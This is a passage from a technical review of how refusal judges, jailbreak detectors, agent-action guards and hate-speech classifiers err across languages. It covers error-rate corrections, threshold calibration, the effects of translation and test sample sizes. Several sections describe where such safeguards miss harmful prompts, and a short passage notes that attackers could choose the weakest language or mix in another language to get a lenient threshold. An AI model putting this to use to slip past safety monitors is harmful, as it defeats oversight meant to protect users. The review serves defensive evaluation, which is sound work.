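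The test score is limited evidence that the classifier detects refusals. The classifier reads the prompt as well as the reply, and in both the training and the test data every harmful prompt comes with a refusal and every harmless one with an answer. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score by recognising harmful prompts and ignoring the replies. If the new classifier does this even in part, it will count compliant replies to harmful prompts as refusals, which would raise the measured refusal rates. A fairer test would include harmful prompts with compliant replies and harmless prompts with refusals, labelled by people.

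Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for a closer analysis of the replies. Reviewers accepted 92% of its verdicts on safety behaviour in Amharic, 96% in Swahili and 90% in Yoruba, based on 450 annotations in each language. The judge also had a category for replies that were unhelpful only because they were incoherent, incomplete or off the point. Such replies were common in the African languages. A judge that can only choose between "refusal" and "answer" could count them as refusals, which would make a model with a poor command of the language look cautious.

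Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge because the other candidate models did not reliably return judgements. They retried each blocked judgement up to three times but never got a result for many of them.

| Judge | Failed judgements on harmful prompts, English | Failed judgements on harmful prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
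| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A researcher who used Gemini 3.8 Flash and dropped the failures would keep nearly all the English cases but less than two thirds of the African-language ones. The dropped cases would probably not be random, so a comparison between the languages could be wrong even if every remaining label were right.

### Correcting a refusal rate

A judge's misses lower the measured refusal rate and its false positives raise it:

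observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in each of two languages, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 3% in both. If the judge's recall is 96% in the first language, the measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 77%. If its recall is 56% in the second, the measured rate is 45%. The model appears much less safe in the second language, although it refuses equally often in both.

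Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

After correction, both measured rates are 80%, but only if the researcher uses the right error rates for each language. If the researcher assumed that the English recall of 96% also held in the second language, the corrected rate there would be 46%, hardly better than the uncorrected one.

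Measuring the judge's recall requires a large sample of human labels. If people identify 50 refusals in the second language and the judge finds 56% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A recall of 70% would imply a true refusal rate of 63%, and a recall of 42% would imply an impossible 109%. With 500 refusals, the estimated true rate narrows to between 74% and 87%. Reviewers also need to read replies that the judge classified as answers, because these include the refusals it missed.

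A judge's error rates can also differ between models and kinds of request. In the Japanese test, the same judge had a recall of 44% for one model and 67% for the other. It put the first model's refusal rate at 17%, while people counted 38%. Correcting the 17% with the second model's recall would raise it only to 25%. In Telugu, the false-positive rate of 28% can't apply to harmless requests in general, because the judge labelled no more than about a fifth of the replies to them as refusals, whichever model and instructions Garg and colleagues used. Most of its errors were probably on harmful requests.

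Comparisons within one language are safer than comparisons across languages. If a judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, the measured refusal rate changes by the true change multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Garg and colleagues found that telling a model it was undergoing a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. Constant error rates in the judge could have shrunk these increases but not created them. The difference between the two increases is less reliable, because the judge's error rates may vary by language.

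The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the Bashkir result could be due to judge error. WildGuard counted refusals in 12.1% of the replies to harmful requests in Bashkir and 95.1% in English. For the true rates to be equal, it would have to miss about seven out of eight Bashkir refusals, assuming no false positives. An error of that size is unlikely if WildGuard read English translations of the replies, but more plausible if it read the Bashkir text. With the 44% recall from the Japanese test, the true refusal rate in Bashkir would be about 27%, still far below English. The same question about translation applies to the refusal rates in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, including the finding that one model answered most harmful requests in Yoruba.

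### When the model really does behave differently

Some differences in refusal rates between languages are too large to be explained by judge error. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked models to rewrite hate speech inoffensively without changing its meaning, which is a harmless request even though the text is hateful. Nine models refused between about 3% and 32% of the English texts, depending on the model and the dataset. Refusals were mostly rarer in other languages. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese texts, but Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish ones.

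The texts came from a different dataset in each language, so these figures don't isolate the effect of language. Im and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, where they translated English hate speech into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite it, and translated the result back. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. If the model had refused just as often, the judge must have missed more than nine-tenths of the refusals it caught without translation. It is more likely that the model refused less often, although the translation may have softened some of the insults before the model saw them. Im and colleagues think models are less sensitive to harmful content in Chinese, so the lower rate may not mean that the model was better at recognising harmless requests.

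The exact rates are less certain than the direction. The judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, also counted replies as refusals if they did the task but added moral advice. Im and colleagues checked it on 200 replies, half of which it had flagged. It agreed with the human consensus on 87%, a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two annotators. Assuming the sample was typical, if all 26 errors were among the flagged replies, the true English rate would be about 9% instead of 11.78%. If the errors were evenly divided between flagged and unflagged replies, it would be about 22%, because unflagged replies are much more numerous and even a modest share of missed refusals among them would add many to the total.

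Garg and colleagues found the opposite pattern for ordinary harmless requests. When the prompt didn't mention testing, the models refused 6.9% of these requests in the Indian languages and about 1.6% in English. A judge with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 5 or 6% in the Indian languages could produce that whole gap. Outside Telugu, native speakers rejected between 4 and 7% of the judge's labels, but Garg and colleagues don't report how many of those errors were replies to harmless requests wrongly labelled as refusals. Native speakers would need to review a larger sample of replies to harmless requests, in both English and the Indian languages, to show whether the models refuse more of them in the Indian languages.

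## The same requests in many languages under one threshold

To isolate the effect of language better than Im and colleagues could with separate datasets, a researcher can translate one set of prompts into several languages and run the same detector on every version at the same threshold. The topics, labels and share of harmful prompts then stay the same, and each translation has an English original to compare it with. Any change in the false-positive rate or miss rate comes from the language or the translation.

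### What translation adds

Translation can raise or lower the measured error rates. If the software weakens an attack, a detector may score it lower, and the researcher will count a miss even though the text is no longer dangerous. *MIPIAD* (2026), a study of attacks machine-translated into Bangla, warns of this problem. It also warns that translation software leaves traces in its word choices, which can make a classifier look better than it is.

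Translated prompts also keep the subject matter of the originals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that they still refer to people and institutions from the English-speaking world, where a local writer would name local ones. A translated test therefore measures how well a detector handles a language, but the detector may perform differently on prompts that speakers of that language write.

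*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* checked its translations by translating the prompts back into English and scoring how many short character sequences they shared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100. Yet when the researchers replaced easy harmless prompts with ones that resembled harmful requests, the AUROC of a probe trained on English fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the large fall in Telugu. It could explain part of the 0.416 fall in Amharic, which had the worst translation score. The check is imperfect because the same software translated in both directions and may have undone some of its own mistakes.

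Another check is to translate everything twice with different software. If the error rates differ between the two versions, some of the apparent effect of language comes from the translator.

### Similarity to English jailbreaks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, used two translators to test a detector that needs no training. They collected 13,811 English jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety measures. An embedding model called BGE-M3 turned each one into a list of 1,024 numbers, a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, whatever language they are in. The detector scores a new prompt x by its similarity to the closest stored jailbreak:

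s(x) = max f(x) · c

Here f(x) is the vector for the new prompt, c is the vector for a stored jailbreak, and the maximum is over all stored jailbreaks. Every vector has length 1, so s(x) = 1 means a perfect match. The detector flags the prompt if s(x) reaches the threshold.

The researchers translated four English test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, a small open translation model. They chose a threshold of 0.66 on English data and proposed it for all languages. The table shows results for the test set from the same collection as the stored jailbreaks.

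| Version of the prompts | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 2% |
| Russian, Google Translate | 55% | 9% |
| Chinese, Google Translate | 52% | 11% |
| Arabic, Google Translate | 46% | 17% |
| Russian, M2M100 | 44% | 18% |
| Chinese, M2M100 | 38% | 22% |
| Arabic, M2M100 | 29% | 30% |

The paper doesn't state the threshold behind these rates, but its other results imply that it was almost certainly 0.66. The Arabic results require a threshold slightly above 0.659, and the Chinese results require one below 0.665.

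English has by far the most false positives. The stored jailbreaks are in English, so both harmful and harmless prompts resemble them less, and score lower, after translation. Most of the difference between English and Arabic comes from this drop in scores rather than from poorer separation of harmful and harmless prompts. Assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spreads, the harmless prompts that M2M100 translated into Arabic score about 1.4 standard deviations lower than the English ones, while the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks only from 1.24 to 1.07 standard deviations.

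The translator accounts for part of that shift. Replacing Google Translate with M2M100 lowered the Arabic false-positive rate by 17 percentage points, half the difference between the rates for English and Google's Arabic translation.

When Alanova and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each version to give a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 25.6% of harmful prompts in English and 20.1–22.8% in the translations. These rates are similar, but the detector missed about three quarters of harmful prompts in every language.

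### The test set matters more than the language

The four test sets gave very different results, even in English. The second set consists mostly of prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model), many of which follow standard templates. JailbreakBench and Nvidia's Aegis collection contain more varied harmful requests.

| Test set | English false-positive rate at 0.66 | AUROC, all languages | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
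|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the stored jailbreaks | 80% | 0.77 to 0.83 | 20.1 to 25.6% |
| Second prompt-injection set | 1.8% | 0.98 to 0.99 | 78.5 to 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 55% | 0.66 to 0.72 | 14 to 23% |
| Aegis | 12% | 0.60 to 0.63 | 3.3 to 6.4% |

The last column uses a threshold fitted separately to each test set and each version of the prompts. On the second prompt-injection set, these thresholds ranged only from 0.656 to 0.679 across languages, while the English threshold ranged from 0.679 to about 0.805 across test sets. An operator who set a threshold for each language but used the wrong kind of prompts could still get a false-positive rate many times the target.

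The paper gives two conflicting sets of AUROCs for the second prompt-injection set. Both give 0.993 for English, but one gives 0.847 to 0.884 for the translations and the other gives 0.977 to 0.991. The lower figures can't be correct. With Google's Arabic translations, one threshold caught 92.2% of harmful prompts and flagged 3.9% of harmless ones. This means at least 92.2% of the harmful prompts scored higher than at least 96.1% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC must be at least 0.922 × 0.961, or 0.886, but the paper's lower figure for the same prompts is 0.847.

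Each of the lower figures is within 0.002 of the average of two rates at a threshold of 0.70: the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts let through. The apparent drop from 0.993 to 0.847 therefore comes from using a threshold that is too high for the translated prompts. The detector ranks those prompts almost as well as the English ones.

Alanova and colleagues also placed the detector in front of three language models and report that it cut successful jailbreaks by 96% on the first test set. Their counts suggest that such reductions come with many false positives, though they present the reductions as compatible with very few. The filter missed only about 8 of the 500 harmful Russian prompts from M2M100 (1.6%). At a threshold of 0.66, the detector missed 18% of such prompts and flagged 44% of the harmless ones, so a filter that missed only 1.6% must have flagged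 more than 44% of the harmless prompts.

### Guards that check an agent's actions

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated much less of the detector's input. An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as opening an email or making a payment, and some guards judge each step before the agent takes it. The researchers took 1,220 steps, 352 of them labelled unsafe, and translated only the user's original instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left the proposed action, the record of earlier steps and the label unchanged. Each of the 19 guards kept its own decision rule.

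The table shows five of them, with changes in percentage points.

| Guard | English false-positive rate | Change in German | Change in Amharic | English recall | Change in German | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.8 | 89.2% | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +5.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | +1.7 |
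| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 54.0% | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 43.8% | −7.6 | −3.8 | 91.8% | −0.9 | +1.7 |

These changes are much smaller than those in Alanova and colleagues' study, partly because most of the text stayed in English. But they can still affect users. With German instructions, TS-Guard wrongly blocked 10.7% of safe steps instead of 7.1%, about 50% more.

When all the scores rise or fall together, the false-positive rate and recall move in the same direction. Both fell for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic, which suggests that its scores fell and that a lower threshold might recover some of the missed attacks. Both rose for Nemotron 3.5 30B. For TS-Guard in German, false positives rose while recall fell, which a shift in scores alone can't produce, but the fall in recall amounts to only about nine steps and may be chance.

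Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two controls to separate the effect of language from other causes of changed verdicts. One added or removed a few spaces to measure how often a trivial edit changed a verdict. The other reworded the instructions in English. Among nine guards smaller than 13 billion parameters, French instructions changed 1.5% more of the verdicts than the altered spaces did, and Amharic instructions changed 4.4% more. Rewording in English changed at most 1.4% more for any general-purpose guard.

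The averages depend on only 58 instructions, which account for all 1,220 steps. One was a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris. TS-Guard blocked 12% of its 26 steps before the request was translated into Turkish and 92% afterward.

Translation doesn't seem to affect Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts, but we can infer little from this about how well it reads Amharic. It also gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers deleted the user's instruction. It had been judging the steps from the rest of the record, which was never translated.

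### A confidence threshold in 51 languages

The largest comparison of this kind tests intent classification, not refusal. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a collection of everyday requests to a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They sent each request in 51 languages to commercial interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each interface received a list of 59 possible intents and returned a probability for each. The system would act on a request automatically if the highest probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise defer it to a person.

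One request shows the effect. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna identified the intent correctly in all three languages below, but only the English version reached the threshold.

| Language | Request | Probability of the correct intent | Action at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | hey siri what's the time | 0.98 | automatic |
| Swahili | hey siri saa ngapi | 0.52 | passed to a person |
| Javanese | heh siri jam pira | 0.30 | passed to a person |

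Some gap is expected because the models make more mistakes outside English and should be less confident there. Yao and colleagues therefore compared only requests that a model had answered correctly in both English and the other language. The English version still reached the threshold more often than the version in every other language, on every interface. The gap averaged 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the interface. On gpt-6-luna it ranged from 2 points for Japanese to 37 for Javanese.

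The share of requests that a system handles automatically is its coverage. On gpt-6-luna it was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The requests it did handle were rarely wrong: the highest error rate among them, in any language on any interface, was 8.2%. Much of the cost therefore fell on correct answers that went to a person anyway. Their share of all requests is

accuracy − coverage × (1 − error rate among handled requests).

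For Swahili this is 0.66 − 0.36 × 0.942, or about 32%. For English it is 22%.

A guard works in a similar way when it blocks every request whose probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold. If its confidence is lower in Swahili, harmful Swahili requests will reach the threshold less often and the miss rate will rise. But Yao and colleagues' study can't show whether real guards behave like this, or how the scores of harmless requests change, because none of its questions to the interfaces were about harm.

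### Why calibration error missed the gap

A developer might try to find such a gap with expected calibration error, a standard check. It sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averages the differences. A model that is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9 has no calibration error at that level.

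A model can be perfectly calibrated in two languages and still be less confident in one of them. Suppose it gives every English answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, and gives every Swahili answer 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. The calibration error is zero in both languages, but a threshold of 0.9 lets through all the English answers and none of the Swahili ones.

Something close to this happened with gpt-6-luna. Its calibration error was 4.0% in English and between 2.2 and 5.7% across all the languages, and Yao and colleagues detected no difference from English in any of them. However, its coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. For one of the other two interfaces, calibration error was detectably higher than in English in one language, and coverage was detectably lower in 44. For the other, calibration error was detectably higher in six languages and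 coverage detectably lower in 47.

Calibration and coverage can both get worse in another language. In a smaller test, gpt-6-luna had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Of the answers that reached the 0.9 threshold, 11% were wrong in English and 29% were wrong in Urdu. Urdu speakers also got fewer automatic answers under the same threshold.

### Was English ahead because it was the original?

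MASSIVE's requests were first written in English, so awkward translations could have lowered the models' confidence in the other languages. To test this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, each with a human translation into English. If translation alone caused the gap, the models should be more confident on the original requests than on the English translations.

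English was still ahead, and by more than before. On requests that a model answered correctly in both versions, the English translation reached the threshold 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than the African-language original. This gap isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the task used 40 different intents and covered only African languages, with 31 to 40 requests in each. But it shows that poor translation out of English can't fully explain why English scores higher.

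### Separate thresholds for each language

Giving each language its own threshold did not close the coverage gap between English and the other languages. Yao and colleagues used half of the 1,000 requests to set each threshold so that at most 5% of the automatically handled requests would be wrong, then measured coverage on the other half. They repeated this with 200 random splits. English coverage was 17.3 to 18.9 points higher than the average of the other languages.

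Separate thresholds for each language make the error rates more equal, but they can't make the model equally good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In languages where it is worse at this, it has to defer more requests to stay within the same error rate, much as with the overlapping scores in the bell-curve example.

In some languages, a classifier that meets a reliability target can label very little by itself. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, studied classifiers that sort news stories by topic and tweets by sentiment. Under a threshold shared by all languages, the tweet classifier labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets by itself and got only 33.8% of them right, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. A separate threshold for Oromo met the reliability target, but the classifier then passed 96.8% of the tweets to a person.

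Separate thresholds also need labelled examples in every language. Yao and colleagues certified a threshold when a statistical test gave 90% confidence that its true error rate was at most 5%. With 300 labels per language, they could do this in 63% of attempts on Microsoft's interface and 55% on Perplexity's. On gpt-6-luna, they succeeded in only 18% of attempts, even with 500 labels. Without certification, about half of the fitted thresholds had error rates above the 5% target on new requests.

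A few examples may be enough to set a new threshold if the ranking is already good and the target is less strict. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* built harmfulness probes from ten languages with plenty of training data and applied them to six with little, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Harmful prompts scored lower in those six, so thresholds from the original ten were often too high, especially for Qwen and Llama models. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved the results. This is the closest parallel to the shift in Alanova and colleagues' scores. In both cases, a new threshold recovers much of the loss.

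*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* disputes how far that result extends, because the study behind it used harmless prompts that were easy to tell apart from harmful ones. On harmless prompts that were harder to distinguish, the paper's own English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.79 in both Swahili and Telugu, and only 0.56 in Amharic, where a new threshold would help little.

### Translating inputs first

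An operator can instead translate each message into English before classifying it. Yao and colleagues tried this using another OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, as the translator. The table gives the English lead in percentage points. The first two rows count only requests that a model answered correctly in both languages, and the last two compare coverage over all requests.

| English lead | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
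|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.9, original inputs | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| One threshold of 0.9, translated inputs | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Separate thresholds at 5% error, original inputs | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Separate thresholds at 5% error, translated inputs | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, translation removes most of the gap on every interface. It helps much less when each language has to meet the same error target, and on gpt-6-luna, coverage in the other languages rose too little to distinguish from chance. Translation makes the models more confident, but some of that confidence is misplaced. Among the Swahili requests that Perplexity's interface handled automatically, the error rate rose from 4.0% to 6.1%.

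The test may overstate the benefit of translation, because MASSIVE's requests were originally in English and 18.4% of the translations reproduced the original wording. But the gap shrank by about as much when those requests were excluded. Machine translation into English also raised the share of natively written African requests that reached the threshold, by 13.3 to 32.1 points among those answered correctly in both versions.

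Translating the question and the intent descriptions, instead of the user's message, widened the English lead on gpt-6-luna from 8.3 to 18.1 points and made no detectable difference on the other two interfaces. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that translating a guard's instructions into each user's language will even out its scores across languages.

Translating messages into English before the guard checks them is a reasonable idea, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest it, but none of these studies directly tested it. It adds a model call and a delay to every message that isn't in English, and it gives an attacker a second system to fool. If the translator softens a harmful request or refuses to translate it, the guard could miss the request while the main model still receives the original.

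### When one threshold is good enough

With a single threshold, the operator doesn't need to collect labelled examples in dozens of languages or identify the language of each message, which is hard when messages are short or mix languages. Alanova and colleagues chose a single threshold of 0.66 for these reasons, and it worked fairly well on their second prompt-injection set. It caught 94% of harmful English prompts with 1.8% false positives, and 84% of harmful Russian prompts produced by Google Translate with 0.9% false positives. On this set, the detector ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, and the best thresholds for the different languages were close together.

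Neither condition held on their other test sets. An operator can check the second condition with little effort by translating a few thousand harmless messages from real traffic and comparing the share flagged in each language. Checking the first also requires harmful prompts. Where the ranking is poor, the operator could try putting a translator in front of the detector before retraining or replacing the detector.

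Under a single threshold, attackers can look for the language in which harmful prompts score lowest. Separate thresholds for each language reduce this risk, but if the system picks the threshold based on the language it detects, an attacker can add text in another language to get a more lenient threshold.

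## Guard models tested on cases written by native speakers

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters when they chat, but translation software normally produces Hindi in its own script, Devanagari. A test translated from English therefore reveals little about how a guard handles the Hindi that many users write. Native speakers can write test cases in Latin letters and include insults, grievances and targets that an English author would not think of.

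### What native speakers add

For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native-speaking experts write tests of hate-speech detectors in ten languages. The experts started from an English test, HateCheck, but adapted its cases freely. They chose seven target groups to suit each culture, so the Hindi cases include hatred of lower castes. The Hindi cases are all in Latin script, and extra tests cover Arabic and Mandarin typed in Latin letters. Most of the 36,582 short cases come from templates with slots for group names or slurs.

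Röttger and colleagues tried these cases on a classifier they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. In Arabic, it wrongly flagged 90% of statements that quote hate speech to condemn it, compared with 39% in Polish. In Spanish, it missed 57% of hateful statements containing slurs, compared with 23% in Arabic, which it had not been trained on. The researchers suggest that multilingual models may need very different calibration in different languages, including languages they were not fine-tuned on.

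Adapting cases to each language makes languages harder to compare. An Arabic case may be more difficult than its German counterpart for reasons unrelated to language, a problem that translated tests largely avoid. But local content can change the results in ways that are hard to predict. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares translated prompts with culturally adapted ones, though it tests models' own refusals rather than guards. Harmful prompts succeeded more often against Apertus-8B when adapted, in every language shown, but less often against the other models in most languages.

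### Harmless cases that look harmful

About three in ten cases in Multilingual HateCheck are harmless, but the experts wrote them to resemble hate speech. The speaker may quote a hateful statement to condemn it, deny hating a group, or swear without attacking anyone. The English HateCheck also includes "We fought hard for queer rights", and uses "queer" as an insult elsewhere in the test. A detector that reacts mainly to the word will flag both uses.

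A guard will usually flag a much larger share of these cases than of the harmless messages in ordinary traffic, because most ordinary messages look nothing like hate speech. Suppose 1% of harmless messages resemble hate speech, and a guard flags 60% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1.1%, but more than half of the messages it wrongly flags are ones that resemble hate speech. People who discuss or condemn abuse are therefore blocked far more often than other users.

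### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck:

- a list of offensive words, which flags any message containing one of them;
- a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5;
- two sizes of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters;
- PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained in 17 languages, including all eleven in the test, also with a threshold of 0.5.

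They measured false positives on harmless look-alikes, at least 418 per language for the guards. They measured misses on 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate per language, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the share of look-alikes flagged and the second is the share of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
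|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% / 42.1% | 41.3% / 15.0% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| French | 41.9% / 54.3% | 42.0% / 25.0% | 30.3% / 12.1% | 63.0% / 5.0% |
| Portuguese | 57.8% / 24.6% | 43.8% / 28.3% | 25.6% / 12.3% | 63.6% / 3.6% |
| Arabic | 43.9% / 51.7% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7% / 18.6% | 22.7% / 72.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

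Developers built all three guards to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, but Sabadin and colleagues gave them isolated statements and scored the verdicts as hate-speech moderation. Some of the "harmless" statements might reasonably count as sensitive. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which the researchers counted as not flagged. Counting it as flagged would have raised the smaller model's false-positive rate to 78–85% in ten languages and 68% in Hindi.

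The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. They argue that moderation systems assess harm by a message's wording when they should assess what the message does. The experiment tests only their criticism of existing systems and includes no Tuteliq product.

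### Wrong threshold or poor ranking?

To separate the two problems, Sabadin and colleagues calculated each system's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked implicit hate above the harmless look-alikes. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a person labels correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure.

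| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard separates harmful from harmless English cases slightly better than the larger Qwen3Guard, but it flags more than twice as many harmless ones. Much of that difference comes from PolyGuard's threshold, which is low for this task. If its scores for harmful and harmless cases followed bell curves of equal width, a higher threshold could bring both English error rates to about 21%. In Arabic, where its AUROC is 0.59, the same calculation gives error rates of about 44%, so no threshold would make PolyGuard work well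 on the Arabic cases.

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were the guards in French, where the human standard was unusually low because the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful. Röttger and colleagues attribute most such disagreements across the languages to annotators who did not follow the guidelines, while Sabadin and colleagues consider some of the French cases genuinely contested. In English, the standard was unusually high because HateCheck had kept only cases on which most annotators agreed.

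The large Qwen3Guard did better than the small one in most languages, but not in all. Across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the mean AUROC rose from 0.65 for the small model to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Choosing the larger model for its better average would therefore widen the performance gap between languages.

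### The coupling test

Sabadin and colleagues also examined why a system makes different errors in different languages. For each system, they ranked the eleven languages by false-positive rate and by miss rate, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1). A strongly negative rho means languages with many false positives tend to have few misses. They call this pattern "coupling". It would arise if all scores in a language rose or fell together, as in the bell-curve example.

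The toxicity classifier had a rho of −0.73. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, but the threshold was 0.5 in both languages. The classifier therefore missed more hate in French and wrongly flagged more harmless statements in Portuguese. A language's calibration, meaning where its scores fall relative to the threshold, largely determines which error is more common for its speakers.

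Separate thresholds would not reduce the classifier's errors much. Its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 everywhere, so under the bell-curve approximation, even a well-placed threshold would misclassify roughly 40 to 49% of each group.

The coupling was even stronger for the word list (rho = −0.91) because its coverage varied between languages. It flagged 53% of harmless look-alikes in English but only 4% in Arabic, where it missed all the implicit hate.

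For the small Qwen3Guard, rho was only −0.23, which could easily be chance. The model flagged 40 to 50% of harmless look-alikes in every language except Hindi, and its miss rate ranged from 15% in English to 72% in Hindi. Its main weakness was poor ranking, which the coupling test does not measure. The test also has little power with only eleven languages, because rho would have to be beyond about ±0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

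### Why Hindi can look best served

All three guards had their lowest false-positive rates in romanised Hindi, but those rates alone don't show that the guards treated Hindi speakers best. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged few harmless Hindi messages because it flagged few Hindi messages of any kind. It flagged 19.9% of the harmless cases and only 22.9% of the hateful ones, so its flags barely distinguished between the two.

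The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it matched none of the cases. Its false-positive rate was 0% and its miss rate was 100%. Native speakers could classify the cases, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.92. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful cases but flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones.

*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of guards, partly avoids this problem by highlighting good false-positive rates only for guards with a recall of at least 0.5. Applied to the Hindi results, that rule would exclude the word list and both versions of Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard would pass with a recall of 60%, even though it also flagged 57% of the harmless cases. A minimum recall therefore can't replace a measure of how well a guard distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones.

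### How large a gap chance produces

Comparing a guard's best and worst languages exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose a guard's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests 100 cases in each. By chance, some measured rates will be above 10% and others below. Sabadin and colleagues found by simulation that the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 9.2 percentage points.

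| Cases per language | Expected gap, 2 languages | Expected gap, 10 languages | Expected gap, 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

A simple formula comes close to these figures:

expected gap ≈ k × √(p(1 − p) / n)

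Here p is the true error rate, n is the number of cases per language, and k is about 1.1 for two languages, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty. The square root is the standard error of a single measured rate, which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%. Halving the expected gap therefore takes four times as many cases per language.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test over the bootstrap for judging the gap between languages. The permutation test shuffles the results between languages many times to see how large a gap could arise if language made no difference. The bootstrap, a common way to get a margin of error, repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the gap. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals that should have contained a true gap of 10 points 95% of the time did so only 64 to 76% of the time.

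If the error rate is 10% in nine of ten languages, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting that the rate in the tenth is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language. Comparing both false positives and misses takes that many harmless cases and that many harmful ones, or about 4,000 cases in total for a 10-point difference and 16,000 for a 5-point one.

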